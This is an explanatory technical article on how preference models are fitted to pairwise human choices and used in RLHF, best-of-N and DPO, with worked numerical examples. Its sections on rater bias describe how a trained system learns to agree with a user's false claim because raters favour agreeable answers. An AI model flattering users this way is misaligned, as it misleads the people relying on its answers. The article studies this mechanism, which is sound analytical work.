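# Learning preference models from pairwise human choices, and whether those choices are unbiased

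## From human choices to a trained system: the background

Learning from human preferences is a way of training an AI system on people's choices between outputs. A person reads two answers to the same question, or watches two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, fit a statistical model to them, and adjust the system to produce more of what people tend to pick. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release.

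A comparison is one record of a person choosing between two options for the same prompt or situation. The person choosing is called a rater, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. Learning a preference model from comparisons works only as well as the choices reflect what the developer wants, and people choose for many different reasons.

### Why people compare instead of grade

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that turns every outcome into a number. A video game's score can serve as one, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and if the formula is rough, the robot often maximises it without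 doing what anybody wanted.

Written answers are harder still. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences* opens with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and the question of which is better. Most readers could choose one, but hardly any could write down the rule they used.

Another way to avoid the problem is for people to demonstrate the behaviour and for the system to copy it. But people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce themselves. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, which is hard for a person to control.

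Raters could instead score each option out of ten, but different raters may use the scale differently, and the same rater may be harsher at some times than at others. A comparison avoids much of this because one person judges both options at the same moment. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent absolute scores. They also tested whether using comparisons made learning worse, by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward. On the simulated robots, fitting to comparisons worked much better than fitting to the true totals, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

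The price is that a single comparison carries very little information. It records which option won, and nothing about by how much or why.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose the prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The system writes poem A, which rhymes and is cheerful, and poem B, which doesn't rhyme and is slightly odd. A rater reads both and picks B. The developer stores the prompt, the two poems and the rater's choice.

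A preference model is any function that predicts how likely one option is to be chosen over another. It usually gives each response a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability. The usual rule for converting the gap into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the model gave B a 40% chance of being chosen over A. The rater picked B, so the fitting procedure raises B's score a little and lowers A's a little.

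The model is a neural network that processes text, so the change also raises the scores of other poems that resemble B, including poems no rater will see. The method depends on this generalization. Christiano and colleagues trained systems with human feedback on less than 1% of the systems' interactions with their environment. Through the same generalization, a rater's quirk can affect outputs that nobody checked.

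The last step changes the policy, which is the system being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a system that wrote poems like B one time in ten might write them four times in ten afterwards. Because the scores are least reliable on text unlike anything the raters compared, a penalty keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, which is the system as it was before preference training.

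Developers can then collect fresh comparisons on the new outputs and repeat the process. Training can go wrong without these later comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

### Two meanings of "without a reward function"

People describe these methods as working "without an explicit reward function", and they mean two different things by it.

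In every method that learns from comparisons, the reward comes from data, and nobody writes it by hand. Stanford's textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) introduces the subject through this contrast, with human feedback guiding the learning in place of a goal that someone defines beforehand. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a separate network with 6 billion parameters, called a reward model, that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number.

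Direct methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. They still imply a score for each response, which can be calculated from how much more likely the trained policy is to produce it than the reference policy. Direct methods therefore make the same assumptions about raters, and if raters lean towards flattering answers, the trained policy will pick up that lean too.

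### From psychology to language models

Paired comparison is much older than machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed his law of comparative judgment, which assumed that the impression an item makes on a person varies from moment to moment, and that the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. How often people pick one item over another then shows how far apart the two lie on a scale. This let psychologists measure things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the rule for paired comparisons now named after them. Christiano and colleagues liken it to chess ratings, since a gap in score predicts which clip a person will choose just as a gap in rating predicts who will win a game.

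Thurstone wanted a scale to describe judgments. Machine learning uses the same kind of scale as a training target, which is riskier because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress that costs, rewards and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that RLHF inherits methodological tensions from treating them together.

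In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied human comparisons to modern deep learning. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per decision. They could also call a pair equal or impossible to compare. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved on most of the games, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues also used 900 of their own comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function.

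Most of those tasks had a true reward that the researchers hid during training and later used to check the result. Language tasks have no such reward, so the work of Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI is harder to evaluate. They hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a language model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. They first trained it with supervised learning on answers the contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The researchers then trained the language model by reinforcement learning against the fitted reward model, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

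Raters preferred the largest resulting model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original, which has 175 billion. Some of this evidence is close to circular, because the new models were trained on raters' preferences and judged mainly by raters' preferences. Two results make the improvement more convincing. Raters who had produced none of the training data liked the new models about as much, and on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the new models' answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

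### Where human comparisons enter today

RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in early 2023. Lambert now describes it as one part of post-training, which turns a model of internet text into a usable assistant. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions in the expected format. Preference tuning, which uses human comparisons, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. In the newest addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. That model may itself have gone through preference training, so human choices can still influence its judgments.

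Developers still use human comparisons, according to their own documents, which give few details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid crowd workers. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for reinforcement learning, AI-generated data, and chats on which users press the thumbs or feedback buttons. (A thumbs-up is not a comparison, since the user sees no alternative.) Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data and reinforcement learning data among the model's post-training data. Google also sells preference tuning as a service. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, customers supply prompts with two responses each, one marked as preferred, and the tuning makes responses of the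 preferred kind more likely.

OpenAI is vaguer. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with products such as ChatGPT, material from vendors and experienced professionals, and synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, but does not mention comparisons. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cited information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", which may or may not include comparisons.

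Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the number of comparisons in its public summary, so outsiders cannot tell from these summaries how much the comparisons matter relative to checkable rewards and AI feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* likewise marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "not disclosed", partly because Google introduced its list with "for example".

### Choice, preference and value

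A choice is a single event, such as a rater clicking on B. A preference is a disposition, what the rater would favour across many occasions when paying attention. Value is how good an option is by the standard that the training should serve, and nobody observes it directly. For Claude Opus 5, that standard is the set of values described in a document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, at which it aims post-training. For Ouyang and colleagues, it was what the user intended.

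A choice may not reflect the rater's preference, as when the rater clicks the wrong button. Even a sincere preference can conflict with the underlying value, as when the rater favours a confident medical answer that is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user meant. The raters put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers cared most about those. The researchers wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they did not claim to have captured "human values".

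Human choices can contain two kinds of error, noise and bias. Suppose judges at a village baking contest are choosing the best-tasting cake. Noise is error unrelated to what the cakes are like, such as a judge occasionally mixing up two plates. With enough judges, the better cake still wins. Bias is error that shifts choices in the same direction whenever an option has some feature other than value, as when judges favor cakes with thick icing. Adding more judges who share this bias makes the wrong result look more certain.

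Learning value from comparisons requires an unbiased-choice assumption, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that the more valuable option wins more often than not. The strong form is that the log-odds of a choice are proportional to the difference in value. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of an option's chance of winning to its chance of losing. If people pick A over B three times for every time they pick B, and B over C at the same rate, the strong form requires them to pick A over C nine times for every time they pick C, while the weak form requires only that they pick A more than half the time.

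The difference matters because a trained system's output is usually random. One policy might always write B, while another writes A half the time and C the other half. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C is not enough to determine which policy is better on average. That depends on how much better A is than B and how much better B is than C, which only the strong form provides.

A made-up example shows the effect of bias. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 in log-odds, so unbiased raters would pick A 62% of the time. If B is longer and the raters' preference for length shifts the log-odds by 0.3 in B's favour, they pick A only 55% of the time. The order is still right, but the measured gap between A and B is too small. If the shift is 1.0, they pick A just 38% of the time, so the order is wrong and even the weak form of unbiasedness fails. Collecting more comparisons with the same bias would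 not fix this.

Noise alone can also make the strong form fail. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is. The worse clip then wins at least 5% of comparisons no matter how bad it gets, so the log-odds stop growing. A developer who knows the rate of random answers can correct for it by building it into the model, as Christiano and colleagues did. Correcting a bias requires knowing which feature the raters lean towards and how strongly.

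Ouyang and colleagues found that their training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every rater independently picked the more popular answer with the same probability on every pair, that probability would be about 84%, which gives a rough idea of how much noise there is. But a high rate of agreement is not evidence that raters are picking the better answer, because raters who all like long answers will also agree more often.

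## Fitting a score to choices

Raters often disagree about the same pair, so a preference model needs to include some randomness rather than assume that the better answer always wins. The meaning of the fitted scores depends on the source and distribution of that randomness.

### Value plus a random term

Economists call the standard account of uncertain choice random utility. Each option has a fixed value. At the moment of choice, a person's impression of an option is its value plus a random term, and the person picks the option with the larger total. This is essentially Thurstone's idea from the 1920s. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, trace the idea into economics, where Daniel McFadden used it to predict demand for the San Francisco area's rapid transit system before the system existed.

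Write V(A) and V(B) for the values of two options, and ε(A) and ε(B) for the random terms. A wins when

V(A) + ε(A) > V(B) + ε(B),

which is the same as saying that ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than V(A) − V(B). So the chance that A wins is the chance that the difference between two random terms falls below the value gap. The rest depends on how the random terms vary.

If they follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then their difference is normal too and the result is Thurstone's model. If they follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. There is a way to see this without calculus. Call the impression of an option U. When the random term is Gumbel, the quantity e^(−U) behaves like the wait for an alarm clock that can ring at any moment, with an average rate of e^V rings per minute. A larger impression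 means a shorter wait, so A wins if its clock rings first. With two such clocks, the chance that A's rings first is its share of the total rate:

P(A wins) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the value gap, V(A) − V(B), so the log-odds of choosing A equal that gap. This equality is the strong form of the unbiased-choice assumption.

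The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models make nearly the same predictions for close pairs. If their curves have the same slope in the middle, a value gap of 0.5 gives the better option a 62% chance under both. At a gap of 6, the worse option wins about 1 time in 400 under Bradley–Terry and about 1 time in 12,000 under Thurstone. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, say the logistic curve is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient, citing work on chess ratings. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes normally distributed performances to the Bradley–Terry model, although strictly that assumption is Thurstone's.

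The randomness in choices can come from variation within one rater or from differences between raters. Thurstone modelled one person whose impressions vary. Sun and colleagues instead assume that each rater is perfectly consistent but judges each response a little too high or too low, and that the randomness comes from which rater gets the pair. Both assumptions give the same formula, and a dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish them. Sun and colleagues call these deviations biases, but in their model the deviations have the same distribution for every response, so they average out over raters and count as noise.

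### The loss and one step of training

Nobody knows V, so the developer fits a score s in its place. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function and the logarithm is natural. In words, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually did. Minimising its average over the dataset is maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

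In the example of the two goldfish poems, the model gave poem B a 40% chance and the rater picked B, so the loss is 0.92. The slope of the loss determines the direction and size of the change to each score. If p is the probability the model gave to the actual choice, the step raises the chosen option's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the other's by the same amount. Here 1 − p is 0.6, so with a step size of 0.1, B's score rises by 0.06 and A's falls by 0.06. The model's prediction for B then goes from 40% to about 43%. If the model had already given B 95%, each score would have moved by only 0.005. If it had given B 5%, each would have moved by 0.095. The choices that the model gave the lowest probability therefore move the scores most, and these include raters' misclicks on easy pairs.

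Now suppose many raters see the same two poems and 70% pick B. Training raises B's score for seven choices in ten and lowers it for the other three, and these updates balance when the model predicts exactly 70%. The score gap is then the log-odds, log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the general result that the ideal score gap is the log-odds of the choice, which equals the difference in underlying reward if the Bradley–Terry model is true. Without the logarithm in the loss, training would maximise the average probability given to the actual choices. The gap would then grow without limit in favour of whichever poem won more often, and a 51% favourite would look like a 99% one.

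But most responses get few raters. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public leaderboard built from more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In the usual reward-model training data, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Statisticians had the same problem when they wanted to rate sports teams before a season began, and in 1973 Springall solved it by predicting a team's strength from its features. A reward model similarly predicts a response's score from features that the network extracts from text.

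Sun and colleagues prove that the fitted score gaps approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the true reward varies smoothly with the features and the network is a suitable size. But the errors grow when one option nearly always wins, because moving a prediction from 98% to 99% changes the score gap by 0.70, while moving it from 50% to 51% changes it by 0.04. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in value.

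### What the choices leave undetermined

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Scores are only partly identifiable, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the gaps between those scores unchanged, so the change can't be seen from comparisons between those responses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the developer can shift the scores by any function of the prompt without affecting the fit. A tax answer that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a goldfish poem that scores 1.

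Comparisons across prompts would put the scores for different prompts on the same scale. Sun and colleagues got better reward models with such comparisons in simulations, especially when the answers to any one prompt were of similar quality. Their raters were existing reward models, which output a number for any prompt and response. People may find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as an answer about taxes and a poem.

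Choices also don't reveal the scale of value. If every value doubles and the spread of the random terms doubles too, all the choice probabilities stay the same. A score gap therefore measures a value gap in units of noise. The usual remedy, which Koyejo describes, is to fix the spread of the noise at a standard amount. The fitted scores then have a scale, since doubling a score gap from 1 to 2 raises the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scored option from 73% to 88%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls the reward "scale-free", which is true only of the underlying value.

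If raters struggle to choose between two medical answers but easily choose between two table layouts, the medical answers may get the smaller score gap, even though the medical choice matters more.

Sometimes the comparisons do not determine a finite gap between two scores. If A beat B in the only comparison between them, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is best. If nobody compared A or B with C or D, the comparisons don't show how the two pairs' scores relate. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* describes the lack of a unique best fit as a well-known problem with the Bradley–Terry model. With one comparison per response, the scores stay bounded mostly because the same network weights have to score every response and because the developer chooses when to stop training.

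### What the formula takes for granted

The model gives each option one number. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can reproduce their choices. Systematic disagreement between groups of raters causes a similar problem.

It also gives every option the same amount of noise. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that common practice is to learn only the score and ignore the variation in how people evaluate a response. This can do more harm than it seems. For example, some readers might love a strange poem, X, and others hate it, while two other poems, Y and Z, are conventional. X is slightly more valuable than Y, and Y is clearly more valuable than Z. X beats Y 52% of the time and Z 65% of the time, while Y beats Z 80% of the time. (Normal noise would produce these figures if impressions of X varied about 3.4 times as widely as impressions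 of the others.) The more valuable poem usually wins in every pairing, so the weak form of the assumption holds.

The Bradley–Terry fit still gets the order wrong. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted order follows the overall share of wins, which is 64% for Y and 58.5% for X. Y scores about 0.16 higher, so the model predicts that X will lose to Y, although X wins that pairing. The fit wrongly represents the mixed reactions to X as lower value. One response is to model a distribution of possible quality for each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case under particular assumptions about the distributions.

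The remaining assumption is that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options does not depend on what else is on offer. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this as an axiom in 1959. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad, adding a sandwich to the menu should not change that ratio. Luce's axiom leads to the same formula as the Gumbel noise, extended to any number of options. Each option has a strength, e^V, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that strength.

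In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's axiom. A man chooses a Debussy recording 60% of the time when it is paired with either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, played by the same orchestra under different conductors. He has no preference between the two Beethoven recordings. The strengths are then 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven, so by the axiom he should pick Debussy only 3 times in 7, about 43%, when offered all three. Adding a second, nearly identical Beethoven recording would therefore make him more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. It is far more plausible that he would still choose Debussy about 60% of the time and divide the other 40% between the two Beethoven recordings.

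Debreu's example works because impressions of similar things rise and fall together, which also affects pairwise choices, even though a rater who sees only two answers never faces his menu. Take two copies of a poem, one with a typo. A reader's mood affects both copies equally and cancels out, so the clean copy might win 95% of the time. The model converts 95% into a score gap of 2.9, which is large for one typo. Koyejo notes that the standard logistic models don't capture such shared noise, but a joint normal distribution over the random terms can.

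Truong's lecture *Human Preference Models*, which follows Koyejo's, adds the broader criticism that real choices depend on how someone poses the question, on the chooser's emotional state and on which option is the default, as with pension plans and organ donation. Truong's partial rebuttal is that a modeller can always add more context to the model, but this helps only with context that somebody recorded.

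### A correct answer and an agreeable one

Suppose a user asks an assistant to confirm something false. One response corrects the mistake and the other goes along with it. The first response is better by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, judged by the standard the training should serve. Raters who followed the Bradley–Terry model with no bias would choose the first response 62.2% of the time, and the fitted gap between the two scores would be 0.5.

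First, add noise. Raters judge as before, but 20% of the labels flip at random, perhaps because of a confusing interface. The correct answer now wins if a rater favoured it and the label survived, or if a rater favoured the other answer and the label flipped:

0.622 × 0.8 + 0.378 × 0.2 = 0.573

The log-odds of 57.3% are 0.30, so the fitted gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.30. The order is still right, but the noise distorts the spacing because large gaps shrink more than small ones. A true gap of 3 would shrink to about 1.2. The fitted gap has a ceiling of 1.39, and the random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed also create a ceiling. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original 62.2% by subtracting 0.2 from 0.573 and dividing by 0.6.

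If there are no flips but raters' liking for agreement adds 0.8 to their impression of the agreeable answer, the gap they respond to is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The agreeable answer then wins 57.4% of the time, and the fitted gap is 0.30 in the wrong direction.

The favourite in each of the two datasets wins about 57% of the time, and the raters look equally unsure in both. The win rates don't show that one favourite is the right answer and the other is the wrong one.

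More comparisons make the fitted gap more precise. For n comparisons of this pair, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the win rate. The table gives the range in which the fitted gap would fall 95% of the time. The gap is positive when the correct answer scores higher, and its true value is 0.5.

| Comparisons | With 20% of labels flipped | With a bias of 0.8 for agreement |
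|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.10 to 0.69 | −0.70 to 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 to 0.42 | −0.43 to −0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 to 0.34 | −0.34 to −0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.28 to 0.31 | −0.31 to −0.29 |

With 100 comparisons, the biased raters have about a 5% chance of favouring the correct answer overall by luck. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance is about one in a million.

In the biased case, the fit still correctly recovers what raters respond to, which is value plus 0.8 for agreement. Separating the two requires information from outside these comparisons.

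### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need the Bradley–Terry model, because a score only has to rank responses correctly to find the good ones. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as squaring positive scores, leaves the best response unchanged. They therefore drop the logistic curve and assume only that a rater's chance of choosing the better response starts at 50% for equal values and rises with the value gap. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are both special cases of this assumption.

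A simpler alternative to the usual Bradley–Terry fit ignores which responses were compared with each other. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether that response won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry reward models, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

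These experiments support the claim about noise but have little bearing on bias, because the raters were simulations built to satisfy the assumption. Existing reward models supplied the "true" values, and the simulated raters made mistakes more often on close pairs, with error rates between 5% and 38%. None of them favored agreement or length beyond the value they were meant to report. The test of success was also lenient for a theory about order, because the spacing of the scores made no difference. Sun and colleagues had the language model write 500 responses and kept the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N sampling.

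Their formal guarantee covers fewer cases than the argument around it. The proof assumes that raters are right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs. To guarantee the correct order on even 80% of pairs, raters must be right about 97% of the time. In the example above, flipped labels leave the correct answer winning only 57.3% of the time, which is far too low for the guarantee to apply, although enough data still produces the correct order.

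Other uses of the score depend on more than how it orders responses. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the reference policy ideally multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Wang and colleagues consider two responses, one that beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. A person would see little difference. With the penalty weight β set to 1, training on the raw Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. Wang and colleagues propose a transformed score that levels off once a response is good enough, which keeps the two responses in the same order but reduces that factor to 1.01. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed scores gave better results at the same distance from the starting policy,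 as judged by other language models.

The spacing of scores also affects how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if the responses the policy is likely to write all get nearly the same score. For instance, a reward model might score sense far above gibberish but good answers only slightly above mediocre ones. The gradient that reinforcement learning follows is then close to zero. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises that minimum tenfold. In one theorem about a simplified policy, a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong raises the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. Their experiments with language models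 of up to 8 billion parameters support the general result that accuracy alone doesn't make a good reward model.

So Sun and colleagues' argument relaxes the strong form of the unbiased-choice assumption, at least for best-of-N sampling, but it still needs the weak form. Biased raters who choose the correct answer 42.6% of the time violate that weak form, and a classifier trained on their choices would rank the agreeable answer first, just as a Bradley–Terry model would.

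Raters can be right on average and still have this bias. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 in four pairs out of five and by 0.5 in the fifth, and the incorrect answer gets a bonus of 0.8 for agreement in every pair. Raters then choose the correct answer about 77% of the time on the first four pairs, but still favour the agreeable answer on the fifth. Overall, they choose correctly about 70% of the time, which looks like ordinary noisy labelling.

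## Using the preferences to change behaviour, with and without a reward model

A fitted preference model only predicts choices. To change what the system writes, a developer has to weigh the model's scores against the system's existing behaviour.

### The objective and its solution

Most methods start from the same objective. For each prompt, the policy π should earn a high average score while staying close to the reference policy π_ref:

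maximise: (average score of π's responses) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the scores are reliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

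This objective has an exact solution. Start with a candidate policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(s(y)/β) / Z

Here s(y) is the score, and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × e^(s(y)/β) over every possible response to the prompt. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Putting this expression for the score into the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

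β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(s/β) and then rescaled.

In the goldfish example, suppose the reference policy writes cheerful poems like A 90% of the time and odd ones like B 10% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer B, the score gap is 0.85. With β at 1, the solution multiplies the odds of B by 2.3, so the policy writes B 21% of the time. That share rises to 40% with β at 0.47 and to 99.8% with β at 0.1, even though 30% of raters preferred A. A smaller β amplifies any preference in the scores, including a biased one.

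The formula also makes one identifiability problem harmless. We can't tell from comparisons whether all the scores for one prompt are 10 points too high, but adding 10 to all of them multiplies every e^(s/β) by the same factor, and dividing by Z cancels it. The scale of the scores does matter. When random flips shrank a true gap of 0.5 to a fitted gap of 0.30, the effect on that pair was the same as raising β from 0.3 to 0.5. Noisier raters therefore produce a policy that stays closer to the starting model, even if β doesn't change.

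### Two ways to use a reward model

Nobody can apply the formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over more possible responses than any computer could list. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty for that response:

net reward = s(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

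An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes responses with high net reward more likely, and the cycle repeats. In the poem example with β at 0.47, B starts with a net reward of 0.85 and A with 0, so training makes B more common. As this happens, B's penalty grows, while A gets a growing bonus as it becomes rarer. When B reaches 40%, both have a net reward of about 0.19, and shifting probability between them no longer raises the average.

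This takes a lot of computation and engineering work for a large model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the policy has to generate fresh samples throughout training, and that engineers have to keep the divergence stable and tune several sensitive settings.

Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The reference policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If B outscores A and the reference policy writes B 10% of the time, then with five samples the user gets B unless all five poems are like A, which means 41% of the time. With sixteen samples, the user gets B 81% of the time. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which limits how far best-of-N can depart from that policy.

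Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. If 51% of raters preferred B, best-of-five would still return B 41% of the time, while the reweighting formula with β at 0.47 would raise B only from 10% to 11%. A developer who trusts the raters' ordering but not the sizes of the gaps therefore has a reason to choose best-of-N, but concern about near-ties is a reason to avoid it.

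The drawback is that the model must generate N responses to every user query. Rafailov and colleagues call the method high-performing but computationally impractical even for moderate N. In their dialogue experiments, its benefit levelled off at about 128 responses per query.

### Direct preference optimisation, step by step

The reweighting formula turns scores into a policy. DPO runs it backwards. Any policy is the best response to some set of scores, and the rearranged formula gives those scores:

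s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z, so it cancels, and with it goes the one quantity that nobody could compute:

P(A beats B) = σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

The rest is the same maximum-likelihood fit as for a reward model. For each comparison,

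loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

Training adjusts the weights of the policy itself to lower this loss. The program only calculates how probable the policy makes two existing responses, so the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. The implied score of a response y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Whole poems have tiny probabilities, so their logarithms are easier to work with. Suppose log π_ref is −50 for poem A and −60 for poem B, which makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B under the reference policy. Suppose also that a rater picks B and that β is 0.1.

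At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implied scores are zero, the predicted chance of B winning is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. After some training, log π has risen to −58 for B and fallen to −51 for A. The implied scores are now 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for B and 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 for A. The gap of 0.3 gives B a 57% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.55. The next step pushes B up and A down with a strength proportional to β × (1 − 0.57), so the choices with the lowest predicted chance have the largest effect, as they do in fitting a reward model.

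If 70% of many raters pick B, the updates balance when the gap in implied scores reaches 0.85. By then the odds of B against A have grown by a factor of about 4,800, as the reweighting formula implies for this β. The implied scores now fit the raters' choices perfectly, but the policy still writes A 4.6 times as often as B because its starting odds favoured A so heavily.

The loss depends only on how the two log-probabilities move relative to each other. If B had fallen from −60 to −61 and A from −50 to −54, the loss would also be 0.55, even though the policy would have become less likely to write either poem. The lost probability goes to other poems, which raters may never have seen. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses.

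### What DPO keeps

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but its derivation still relies on the Bradley–Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) distinguishes two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces pairwise choices with a score for each response, and the second assumes that a reward model will generalize to responses unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids only the second approximation.

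DPO therefore passes on raters' biases as a reward model would. In the earlier example, where the agreeable answer wins 57.4% of comparisons, DPO learns the same 0.30 gap in that answer's favour. The bias may be harder to notice, because there is no separate scoring network to query and an auditor has to calculate the implied scores from the trained and reference policies. Contrastive preference learning, a related method, uses a similar substitution but makes a different assumption about what people's choices show.

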